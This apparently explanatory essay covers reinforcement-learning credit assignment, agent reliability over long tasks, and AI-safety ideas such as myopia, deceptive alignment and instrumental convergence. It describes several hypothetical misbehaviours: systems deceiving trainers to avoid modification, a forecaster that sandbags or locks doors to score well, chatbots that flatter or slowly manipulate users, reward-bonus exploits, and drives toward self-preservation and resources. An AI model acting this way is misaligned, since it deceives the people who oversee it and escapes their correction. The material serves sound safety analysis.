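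The agent can instead wait for the episode to end and credit each step with the whole return that followed, so one success updates all 20 links. For this chain, that only halves the total number of attempts. With one-step updates, each success removes one guess, so the second success takes about half a million attempts, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. All 20 successes take about 2.1 million attempts, and the first accounts for half of them.

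Whole-episode returns, by contrast, are noisy because they mix an action's effect with everything that happens later. Suppose 20 later events each add or subtract $1 at random. Measuring a $0.50 difference between two actions, with a standard error of $0.25, would take about 640 episodes per action. If an accurate value estimate replaced everything after the first event, 32 would be enough. But early in training the estimates are wrong, and one-step updates spread the errors. Many methods compromise by using real rewards for a few steps and an estimate for the rest.

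### Search and Move 37

An agent that has a model of its environment, such as the rules of a game, can use *search*, which means trying out sequences of actions in the model before acting. This helps it avoid serious mistakes, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Just 20 choices between two actions give over a million sequences. Go offers more than 200 legal moves in a typical position, so no program can search every sequence to the end of the game. Programs instead search some moves ahead and use a *learned value function*, usually a neural network, to estimate the eventual result from the positions they reach. The network can also estimate results for positions it has never seen, if they resemble ones from training.

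AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, combined search with such a network. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play in that situation. The move captured nothing, and the commentators found it strange; one thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. The stone became useful as fighting spread across the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

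AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that Move 37 was necessary, and the program need not have calculated how the stone would help. Its value network could have rated the position highly because similar ones had led to wins. Experts who watched the move could not see its benefit, so an overseer might have rejected it. This matters for proposals, discussed later, to reward an agent based on an overseer's advance approval instead of later results.

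### Paying for progress

A designer can also add rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. A careless bonus can lead the agent to pursue the bonus instead of the goal. If the shop program earned $100 each time it ordered stock for the stall, it could order, cancel and order again to keep collecting the money. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

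Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) gave a solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation a *potential* Φ, such as a rough estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus, and riding away costs one. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the discounted bonuses add up to

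F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting situation s₀. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other form of bonus for moving between situations guarantees this in every environment.

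The ideal potential is the true value V. In the market example with γ = 0.9, applying for the permit would then earn 0.9 × $810 − $729 = $0, and taking the one-off order would earn $500 − $729 = −$229, so a program that looked only at its immediate reward would apply for the permit. Perfect shaping can thus make a short-sighted program act like a far-sighted one, but a designer who knew V would already have solved the problem. A rough potential can still speed up learning, although a bad one can slow it down.

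### One score for dozens of actions

Language-model agents face the same difficulty on tasks such as fixing software or researching a question online. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and reports that such tasks typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn is one response from the model plus any results from the tools it uses. In one software set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The only reward often comes from a single check at the end.

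A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares their scores. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token in the attempt. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each token in those two gets about +1.73 and each token in the other six gets about −0.58. Zhang points out that, in a failed attempt, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

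*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for single turns when training agents to search a collection of documents for short answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. If d is the remaining gap (roughly, the average negative log-probability of the answer), the call's credit is log(d before / d after). Halving the gap gives a credit of about 0.69, and a useless call gives none. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so repeating searches doesn't inflate it. Because a search may return only a list of links, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens one, each call also gets a share of the credit for the next two.

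On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this scheme scored 35.6, compared with 30.0 under outcome-only GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6, compared with 36.4. The untrained models scored 7.2 and 8.4, so the final reward alone produced most of the improvement. Sharing credit across too many later calls lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9, though that comparison rests on single training runs. The scheme resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the potential isn't zero at the end and sharing credit between calls interferes with the cancellation of the shaping terms.

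Finer credit assignment doesn't always help. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several alternatives, including GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO with both models in the BrowseComp-Plus test. *VETTA* (2026), which learns separate values for turns and for tokens, reached 84.9% success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with sparse rewards and 80.7% with more frequent ones.

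Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found a case in which concentrating credit was harmful. Their agent handles requests for a simulated online shop. To exchange a product, it must look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it changes the database. Successful runs needed five to eight such calls, but the checking program could see only changes to the database. In 98% of runs, all the visible progress fell on one turn. The researchers trained copies of the same model on the same attempts and varied how they assigned credit:

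| Training signal | Mean score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, spread over all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, on the turns that made it | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, on random turns | 0.513 |

Giving credit to turns with visible progress worked no better than giving it to random turns, because both left most of the necessary lookups without credit. The comparison covers a single training update with at most five random seeds, so it doesn't show the effect of longer training. The result is compatible with the gains from *TRACE*, which kept the outcome signal on every turn and could credit a lookup as soon as it made the answer more likely.

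Records of past runs may not show which action deserves credit. In an example adapted from Zhang, an agent uses tool A when some hidden condition holds and tool B when it doesn't, and it always succeeds. Its records would be the same whether A works in every case and B only when the condition is absent, or B works in every case and A only when the condition holds. To find out which is true, someone would have to restore the earlier situation and try the other tool, which is often impossible on a live website.

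Other benefits arrive only after the episode ends. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is true of personal advice from chatbots. The advice takes days or weeks to affect people's lives, so training drifts towards immediate signals, such as whether the user liked the answer.

### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

An agent can have a perfect plan and still fail to carry it out. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99 and no mistake can be repaired, the chance of completing all 100 steps of a plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 likewise reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to about 37%.

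*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task an agent can complete half the time, given its reliability on each step. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability p, that length is about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which gives 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement on a one-step test can therefore multiply the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

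One experiment tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

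Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in one response. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

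Later tests also show that assuming a fixed error rate is too simple. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, rejected the assumption that errors are independent for every model and task they studied. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially as the output grew. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model process 400 records while keeping a count and flagging repeated codes. Its error rate on repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second, but it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one recorded count by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When reminded of the correct count, it corrected the error within two steps.

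Recovery matters because real tasks often allow it. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs half its mistakes would finish 100 steps about 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten would finish about 90% of the time. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the new error was of the same type. In a model of execution from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), long-run success depends mainly on how readily an agent detects and recovers from its errors. By contrast, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found almost no recovery within a single response, and an average accuracy gap of about 43% between procedures of 5 and 95 steps.

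### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's measurements, which define a task's length as the time it takes people. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

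The model implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, so the curve is flatter than a constant failure rate predicts. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate after a reanalysis that added a parameter k, with success probability exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ) on a task of length t. Here λ sets the time scale. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate and a k below 1 a falling one. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of one hour, they imply:

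| k | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93% | 6% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% |

A mix of easy and hard tasks can flatten the curve even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, and agents have a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, while the other half are hard and the chance is 10%. Average success is 50% at one hour, 41% at two and 33% at four. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because nearly all the longer tasks that agents complete are easy. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

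Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's cannot rule it out, and uses repeated runs to test how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the rate falls, the two successes should be less likely than the one. In METR's more recent public data, the median result across models was that two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one on a 95-minute task, which suggests that the failure rate rises.

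Zhao found no convincing sign of a falling failure rate in any model, and found evidence against it for the five strongest models in the older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length, and the data aren't enough to confirm that. Another possible explanation is that difficulty grows faster than human time, with no change in reliability during a task. So Ord's constant rate is still possible within single tasks, but his formula shouldn't be used to predict success far from the 50% horizon.

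### Signs of look-ahead inside networks

A network with good value estimates could succeed at a long task without representing later steps while it takes the present one, so success alone doesn't show whether an agent represents them. Researchers have therefore examined networks' internal activity and changed it to see whether behaviour changes too.

Sokoban is a useful test of planning because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in search. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the network's activity. For each square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. When the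 researchers altered the activity to represent a longer route than the agent would normally take, the agent often followed it, which shows that the internal plan helped to cause the moves.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. On puzzles with a clear best line, a probe could predict the network's own second move with 92% accuracy. Replacing the activity on that move's destination square with activity from a slightly different position disrupted the network's choice of first move. The same replacement on most other squares had much less effect. The study used puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions.

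Language models learn to predict one token at a time, but they can also prepare for later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit", the word that line would end with. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that didn't rhyme.

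These experiments concern how far ahead an agent plans, not how distant its goals are, and they cover only short spans: the rest of a puzzle, a few chess moves or one line of verse.

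## Systems that answer each request in isolation

AI safety researchers call a system *myopic* if it optimises only its present step, episode or answer. A system that optimises only its present answer can still plan within it, for example to the end of a line of verse. Researchers became interested in myopia because a system that gives the future no weight would seem to have no reason to deceive its trainers for a later advantage. But the word has several definitions, and some of them allow clearly unsafe behaviour.

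### Rival definitions

*Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if its time discount rate is zero. The rate here is the discount factor γ, and setting it to 0 reduces the discounted return to its first term, r₀. In economics, a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.

An agent with *per-step* myopia optimises the present step and ignores later ones. The behaviour this rules out depends on whether a step is a word, a reply or a week. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a slightly broader definition, under which a goal is myopic if it concerns the state of the world at most one step ahead. *Per-episode* myopia allows trade-offs within an episode but gives no weight to anything after it. For example, a chess program that gives up its queen to win twenty moves later can be myopic per episode but not per step.

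In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a myopic agent as one that "only considers how best to answer the single question" it receives. This definition limits both what the agent's goal is about and how far ahead it reaches.

Suppose the shop's owner asks her program every Monday to forecast the week's sales, and at the end of the week she scores the forecast out of 100 for accuracy. She also uses it to order the following week's stock. An honest forecast scores about 80. A deliberately low one scores 65, but it leads her to order too little, so the shelves sell out the next week and the program can predict that week's sales exactly. Over two weeks, a low first forecast is worth 65 + 100γ and an honest one 80 + 80γ. The program will therefore forecast low if γ is above 0.75.

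With γ = 0, the sales forecaster gains nothing by underestimating. But if it also controls the doors, it can forecast zero sales, keep them locked for the week and score 100, even though it gives no weight to later rewards. Abram Demski raised this problem in a comment on Hubinger's post, writing that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half second.

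Hubinger's definition avoids this if the program aims only to write the number a careful accountant would write from the same records, because locking the doors doesn't change that number.

| What the program cares about | Underestimates to make next week easier | Locks the doors to make its forecast true |
|---|---|---|
| This week's accuracy (γ = 0) | No | Yes |
| Total accuracy over a four-week episode | Yes | Yes |
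| Matching the accountant's answer | No | No |

Hubinger has argued that per-step myopia would be easier to verify than per-episode myopia, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a system optimises over several steps, rather than work out exactly where that optimisation stops.

### Myopic training and myopic systems

In *myopic training*, updates depend only on the score for the present step or episode. In *myopic cognition*, the trained system itself optimises only for the present. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes them by using "reward" for the training score and "utility" for whatever the system is internally trying to maximise. According to the paper, myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, and researchers lack a precise account of what myopic cognition is.

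Even training with γ = 0 can teach far-sighted behaviour if the score reflects later results. Perfect shaping had this effect in the Christmas market example, and the owner could achieve it too by rating each action for its long-term value.

A program trained this way might have learned to seek either the owner's high ratings or the market profits. It would make the same choices in both cases as long as her ratings were accurate. If she overrated a bad plan, a program seeking high ratings would propose it, while one seeking profits would look for something better. An approach called MONA, described later, deliberately uses an overseer's forecasts as immediate rewards.

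The timing of the rating also matters. If the owner rates each of the month's replies only after seeing how the month turned out, each reply in a series that gradually talks her into a bad idea will earn high marks. Training that treats each reply separately will still reward the manipulation, because her ratings already credit each reply for the month's outcome.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the owner asks for a ten-year plan and the program writes it in a single reply. It has to reason about all ten years to do this well, so its planning depth is large. If one reply counts as one step, every definition above classes the program as myopic when it aims only for the best plan by her standards, but none does when it aims for the shop's profit in year ten. Only a program with the second aim has reason to include a clause that would make her rate the plan lower today but would raise profit later.

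The plan itself may still be dangerous. It might include heavy borrowing or buying out a competitor, and whoever follows it will take those steps regardless of the program's goals.

Imitation raises a different problem, because a myopic predictor can reproduce the long-term plans of the person it imitates. Suppose a language model aims only to predict the next word accurately in letters by a woman who is saving for retirement. If someone lets it write whole letters to her bank, one predicted word at a time, the bank will have to deal with letters that further her retirement plans.

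One might expect a less myopic predictor to sacrifice accuracy on one word to do better on later ones. With a fixed text and a standard scoring rule, it can't gain by this. The probability of the next two words x₁ and x₂ is

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁)

so the best forecast for the pair already includes the best forecast for the first word. A trade-off appears only when the model's output affects what it must predict next. A model that imitates a person making a plan and then carrying it out could choose a simple plan, because the later actions would be easier to imitate. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives this as something that a time-limited myopic imitator would never do.

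A chatbot that remembers past conversations can also be myopic, since all the definitions concern the future and a record of the past may only help it answer the current question. Saving the record is harder to classify. A note for next month doesn't help in the present conversation, so a chatbot that cared only about that conversation would have no preference about what to save.

Trainers could rate each note as soon as the chatbot writes it, which would keep training myopic. If they rewarded notes for improving later conversations, the training signal would span several conversations, and the chatbot could earn more reward by saving notes that help it flatter the user. Krueger and colleagues designed a test, described later, for trade-offs between episodes.

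### Why myopia might prevent deception

*Deceptive alignment* is a hypothetical case in which a system has a goal that its trainers didn't intend. It behaves as they want so that they won't change it, then pursues its own goal once they can no longer stop it. Hubinger's argument that myopia prevents this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that deceives in this way gives up something it values now in order to get more later.
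2. A myopic system gives the later gain no weight, so it never makes that trade.
3. A myopic system therefore has no reason to deceive in this way.

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a button to illustrate the trade between present and future reward. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that multiplies next episode's reward by γ will press only if 1 − 10γ is positive, so γ must be below 0.1. The designers want an agent that always presses, because refraining stands for deception, in which the agent gives up reward now for more later.

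Myopia doesn't guarantee honesty. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is rewarded for that same reply, so myopia doesn't discourage this. It also doesn't rule out lies that have no effect on immediate reward, since a myopic system would have no reason to tell or avoid them.

### How a myopic agent might still refrain

An agent may have reason to leave the button alone even if it gives later episodes no weight. In a long series of episodes, each agent is also affected by its predecessor's choice. If they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, compared with 0 if none of them presses.

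Suppose an agent knows that its predecessor reasons much as it does, and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor chose. If the two choices match with probability p, refraining is worth −10(1−p) to the agent and pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it should refrain if p is above 0.55. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this reasoning *superrationality*. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause presses anyway, because its predecessor has already acted.

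Ordinary training may favour pressing. A commenter on the article argues that policy-gradient methods, which reinforce individual actions that lead to reward, teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in such situations. Selecting whole agents from a population could instead favour cooperation.

A myopic agent can also refrain from pressing a button because it doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose pressing gives the agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent that acts after step 1,000. If q is the probability that the agent is past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q, so it should refrain when q is above 10%. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might deceive because of what it would gain if it were already in use.

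In another example, an agent can press one of two buttons. STOP gives it a reward of 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE reduces its reward by 1 but gives the previous episode's agent 10. STOP seems best for an agent that already exists, but its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, deferring would improve its chances of existing. The article suggests that a newly deployed system could reason the same way and defer to the values of its earlier versions.

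These cases depend on unusual reasoning, but an ordinary trade can have a similar effect. If a wholesaler offers the one-week shop program $50 today in return for a payment next month that nobody can cancel, the program gains this week by arranging that payment. It then serves the wholesaler's longer-term interests, although its own goal still covers only one week.

Myopia also doesn't determine what the agent wants in the present. Its goal could be "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. One worrying possibility is that the agent's goal is to do well in training. According to the article, this is unlikely in practice, because such a goal seems more complicated than most training objectives and no series of small improvements seems to lead to it.

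The article describes a deliberately "dumb" decision theory as a possible remedy. Agents that followed it would refuse to cooperate even with copies of themselves, would never doubt who they were and would never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they cause, meets most of these conditions but not the last, because an agent can often do better by changing how it makes decisions. One commenter thought that building such an agent reliably would be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

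### Can a short-sighted system do far-sighted work?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (2021) proposed looking for a simple class of agents that could do everything people want from a powerful AI and would never act deceptively. His best guess for this class was agents that care only about their next action. Researchers would then need a way to recognise such agents and a training method that kept a model in the class.

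Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic about the prospects for safe AI, replied that the first step was the hard part. They discussed an AI that designs a system of microscopic machines whose effects unfold over hours and days. Yudkowsky argued that this task is far-sighted even if none of the AI's parts is, just as a computer can model the future although none of its transistors contains such a model.

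Hubinger answered that the AI could aim for whatever design a trusted process would produce. His example was HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. HCH would be too inefficient to run directly. An AI that imitated it would reason about the machines' distant effects to work out HCH's answer, but its only goal would be to match that answer.

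Another commenter, TekhneMakre, described Yudkowsky's view as a kind of conservation law, in which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about specific distant effects must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this, and Hubinger agreed too. Alex Turner later argued for it on the grounds that a plan that succeeds reliably must change when problems arise, as a route to a shop must change if a road is closed. Both sides therefore accept that a competent myopic system would contain far-sighted reasoning, but they disagree about whether the system could use that reasoning only to produce its answer.

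A commenter called dxu, arguing from their understanding of Yudkowsky's views, said that an imitation accurate enough to reproduce useful planning would also reproduce deception, because both come from reasoning about how to get results. Hubinger replied that one should imitate something that doesn't deceive.

Edouard Harris illustrated this with a trustworthy man called Bob, whose copy could do a million years of thinking in one year. Yudkowsky objected that a faithful copy would come many years too late, and that imperfect copies would kill people if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation. His own plan needed a system whose actual goal was to imitate Bob, and a system that behaved like Bob in training might have some other goal.

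Yudkowsky also asked why the system wouldn't seek more computing power to improve its imitation. Hubinger answered that its goal would rank actions rather than states of the world, so it would have no use for the extra power. He conceded that this alone wasn't quite enough.

Richard Ngo then asked why training a system to imitate HCH wouldn't give it HCH's own long-term goals, since it would have to plan for them anyway. Hubinger agreed that imitation training alone would probably produce the wrong goal, and said the later steps of his plan addressed this. Ngo didn't think those steps explained why a myopic goal would be more natural than a goal of obeying humans. The exchange makes a coherent case that a competent system could care only about its answer, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a system.

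### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to resemble a single rational agent, and proposes a growing collection of AI services as an alternative. LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service can plan many steps ahead within its task, but the task has an end.

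In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler suggested that AI systems could eventually automate essentially all human tasks piece by piece, including research and development, which he described as a collection of relatively narrow technical tasks. On this view, even rapid progress in AI wouldn't require an agent that pursues its own improvement.

The shop could use separate services to forecast sales, propose prices and draft the staff rota. The owner would keep the ten-year goal herself and decide what to request next. None of the services would need a goal concerning year ten, although some would have to reason about that year.

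Carlsmith argues that people will nevertheless want to automate tasks with long-term objectives. Deciding what to request each week is also work, and the shop's owner may want to hand it over. If she tells a program to coordinate the services and maximise ten-year profit, the long-term goal passes from her to the program. Many people besides shopkeepers would value a program that could follow an open-ended instruction to make money with little supervision.

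Current deployments fit parts of both accounts. A coding agent typically starts with a person's request, works within limits on time and computation, and returns a result for someone to check, much as Drexler described. Its tasks are bounded even when they take a person a week.

But many of these systems now have memory. ChatGPT can use information from past conversations, and coding agents can keep notes on a project and resume it days later. A series of bounded jobs can therefore serve one aim for months. Whether that aim belongs to a person or the system depends on who chooses the next job, and people can hand over that choice gradually. Drexler's proposal can still work, but someone has to maintain the boundaries, and Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to expect pressure against them.

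### Scoring replies and scoring conversations

Short horizons also make systems less useful. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that myopic goals often leave an AI willing to accept correction but reduce its performance, and that methods such as process-based supervision, which judges a system's reasoning steps instead of its final results, can only partly offset this loss.

Training that scores each reply alone teaches a chatbot to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Suppose a user requests a short article without naming the audience. A draft written immediately would suit the user 40% of the time, while a draft written after one clarifying question would suit them 90% of the time. If a suitable draft adds 100 points and each reply subtracts 10, drafting at once averages 40 − 10 = 30 points and asking first averages 90 − 20 = 70. But the question contains no draft, so when scored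 alone it gets −10, which is less than the 30 for drafting at once.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *CollabLLM*. For each possible reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue, with a second language model playing the user. They scored these conversations for success at the task, efficiency and how well the chatbot engaged the user, then used the average score as the reward for the original reply.

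The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these rewards and tested it on writing documents, programming and mathematics. On average, it did 18.5% better than the comparison systems, and language models acting as judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. These tests used simulated users, so some of the gains could come from the model adapting to the simulator. In a study with 201 people, though, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

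CollabLLM extends the horizon from a single reply to a whole conversation, but it still doesn't count benefits that arrive weeks later. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They describe someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a possible partner's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately will not penalise them.

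Their paper suggests several ways to train for later outcomes:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to consider another person's perspective.
- A learned value function could predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out.
- The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations by their results, such as whether the user later felt regret. This requires follow-ups days or weeks afterwards.

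The paper proposes these methods but does not test them. It cites evidence that the present approach falls short, including a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. It acknowledges that follow-ups would be noisy and could threaten privacy, but notes that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives and gets little scrutiny.

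Optimising for later outcomes risks rewarding a system for influencing the user. Suppose trainers ask people three months after a decision whether they regret it. An assistant could improve its score by giving better advice, but also by persuading users that they chose well whatever happened, or by teaching them to expect less. Ratings of individual replies reward flattery, but they don't reward gradually changing what someone wants unless this also improves the ratings along the way. An assistant rewarded after three months could accept annoying a user today to make them easier to satisfy later, which is the kind of trade that myopia was meant to prevent.

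To guard against paternalism, Anderson and colleagues want users to choose the assistant's role, see brief reasons when it disagrees with them and be able to overrule it. They also want training to set explicit limits on manipulation. These measures would help most when the user notices the influence, but someone whose standards the assistant has slowly changed may see no reason to overrule it. Outcomes that other people judge, such as an exam result, are harder for the assistant to distort, but no independent assessor decides whether someone should have ended a relationship.

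## Why distant goals make options and resources valuable

Suppose the shop's owner keeps the ten-year deadline but changes her program's goal. The new goal might be to maximise profit, serve as many customers as possible or build the largest teapot collection in the country. With any of these goals, the program has reason to keep some cash in reserve, hold on to good premises and stay in operation.

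The *instrumental convergence thesis* generalises this observation. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (goals it has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom builds on two papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives" unless something counteracts them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example from Atari games, where staying alive helps both an agent that wants to finish the game and one that only wants to see new things.

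The instrumental convergence thesis is most useful when nobody knows an agent's final goal. Bostrom also defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we couldn't infer a system's final goal from its intelligence, but we might still predict some of the steps it would take.

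### Why the length of the goal matters

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can often advance its goal later if it still exists, so it has reason to keep itself in existence. An agent whose goal covers only today has no such reason to exist tomorrow.

Resources also take time to pay off. Suppose spare money left in the shop grows by 0.2% a week, or about 11% a year, and only money paid out to the owner counts as reward. Leaving a dollar in for another week multiplies its discounted value by 1.002γ, where γ is the weekly discount factor. If γ is below about 0.998, the program should pay the money out immediately. Above that, where the effective horizon is more than about 500 weeks, it should let the money grow. With no deadline, it would never pay out and so would never earn any reward.

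Options are valuable even to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. Suppose a landlord offers, for $300, to hold the empty premises next door for a year. There is a 20% chance that expanding will turn out to be worthwhile and add $4,000 to later profit. The option is worth $800 on average to the ten-year program and nothing to the one-week program. Some researchers therefore propose restricting agents that plan for the long term.

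### One place or three

A small example shows how patience affects the value of options. An agent can move to A and stay there, or move to B and then settle in C, D or E. Each place has a random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The agent knows all the rewards before it chooses.

If the agent goes to A, its average reward per step, weighted by the discount factor γ, is R(A). If it goes to B, it gets R(B) for one step and then the best of the other three rewards, so the average is

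(1−γ)R(B) + γ max[R(C), R(D), R(E)]

R(A) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below some number in that range is the number itself. The chance that the agent chooses B is therefore the expected value of the expression above. One random reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, which gives

chance of choosing B = (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

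An agent with γ near 0 compares only A and B, so it chooses B half the time. As γ approaches 1, the time spent in B stops mattering and the agent looks for the best place to settle. Three of the four places it could settle lie beyond B, so it chooses B three quarters of the time.

If the agent has to pass through 50 places with random rewards of their own before it can settle, the chance becomes 1/2 + γ⁵⁰/4:

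| γ | Effective horizon | Chooses B if it can settle after 1 step | Chooses B if it can settle after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 74.8% | 65.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 75.0% | 73.8% |

An effective horizon of ten steps is almost enough when the choice comes immediately, but it makes hardly any difference when the choice is 50 steps away. The effect depends on how far ahead the agent's goal reaches compared with how long its options take to become useful.

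### How Turner and colleagues define power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of example into a general theory. They define an agent's power in a situation as its ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure this, they average over many possible reward functions, where a reward function assigns a reward to every situation:

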